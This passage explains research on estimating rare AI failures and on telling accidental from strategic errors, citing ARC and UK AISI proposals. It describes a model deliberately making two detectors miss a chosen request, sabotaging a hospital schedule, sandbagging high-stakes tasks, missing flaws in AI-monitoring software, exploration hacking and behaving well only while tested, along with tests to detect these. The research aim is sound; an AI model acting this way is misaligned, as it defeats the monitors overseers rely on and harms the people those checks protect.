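Another ARC team avoids sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how averages, correlations and more complex statistics change from one layer to the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew for rarer events. But these networks had random weights. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and a trained network could contain a connection that the chosen statistics don't capture.

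### Errors that a model places

All of these methods estimate how often a failure occurs, which is of limited use if a model can fail selectively. Suppose two detectors pass the test with 30,000 dangerous prompts, so their joint miss rate is probably below 0.01%. If one capable model runs both detectors and aims to let a particular request through, it can make both miss that request while keeping the joint miss rate well below 0.01%. The presumption of independence fails here because the misses are coordinated, which a study of ordinary errors would not reveal.

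UK AISI suggests two partial defences. One is to average over many outputs, so that no single output decides anything important. The other, which it calls unexploitable search, would force a model to choose at random among acceptable solutions. A model that schedules hospital staff could no longer pick the one schedule that leaves a certain ward empty on a certain night. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than intentional ones, so it has also asked researchers to prove that an argument needs less stability if it only has to avoid intentional mistakes.

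Accidental errors should depend on how hard a task is, while strategic errors should depend on what the model could gain. To help distinguish them, testers could compare the model's errors on 1,000 high-stakes tasks and 1,000 equally difficult low-stakes ones. If the model made 30 errors on the first set and 10 on the second, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 trials. But the sets might differ in some way the testers overlooked, and a model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

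Testers could also check whether the model can do what it failed to do. If it finds a security hole in one program but misses the same hole in a program that monitors AI systems, lack of skill probably doesn't explain the miss. UK AISI proposes a related test for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. The test is to train one debater further against a fixed opponent. If the opponent's reward hardly falls, the debater probably wasn't holding back. But a debater that avoided better strategies the first time might avoid them again.

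These comparisons rely on a pattern of errors, so they don't work for a model that fails only once. Investigators would have to examine that run. If D's internal activity marked the prompt as dangerous but D still returned 0, that would be a reason for suspicion, because the detector had the information it needed. However, a fault in D's last step could produce the same result.
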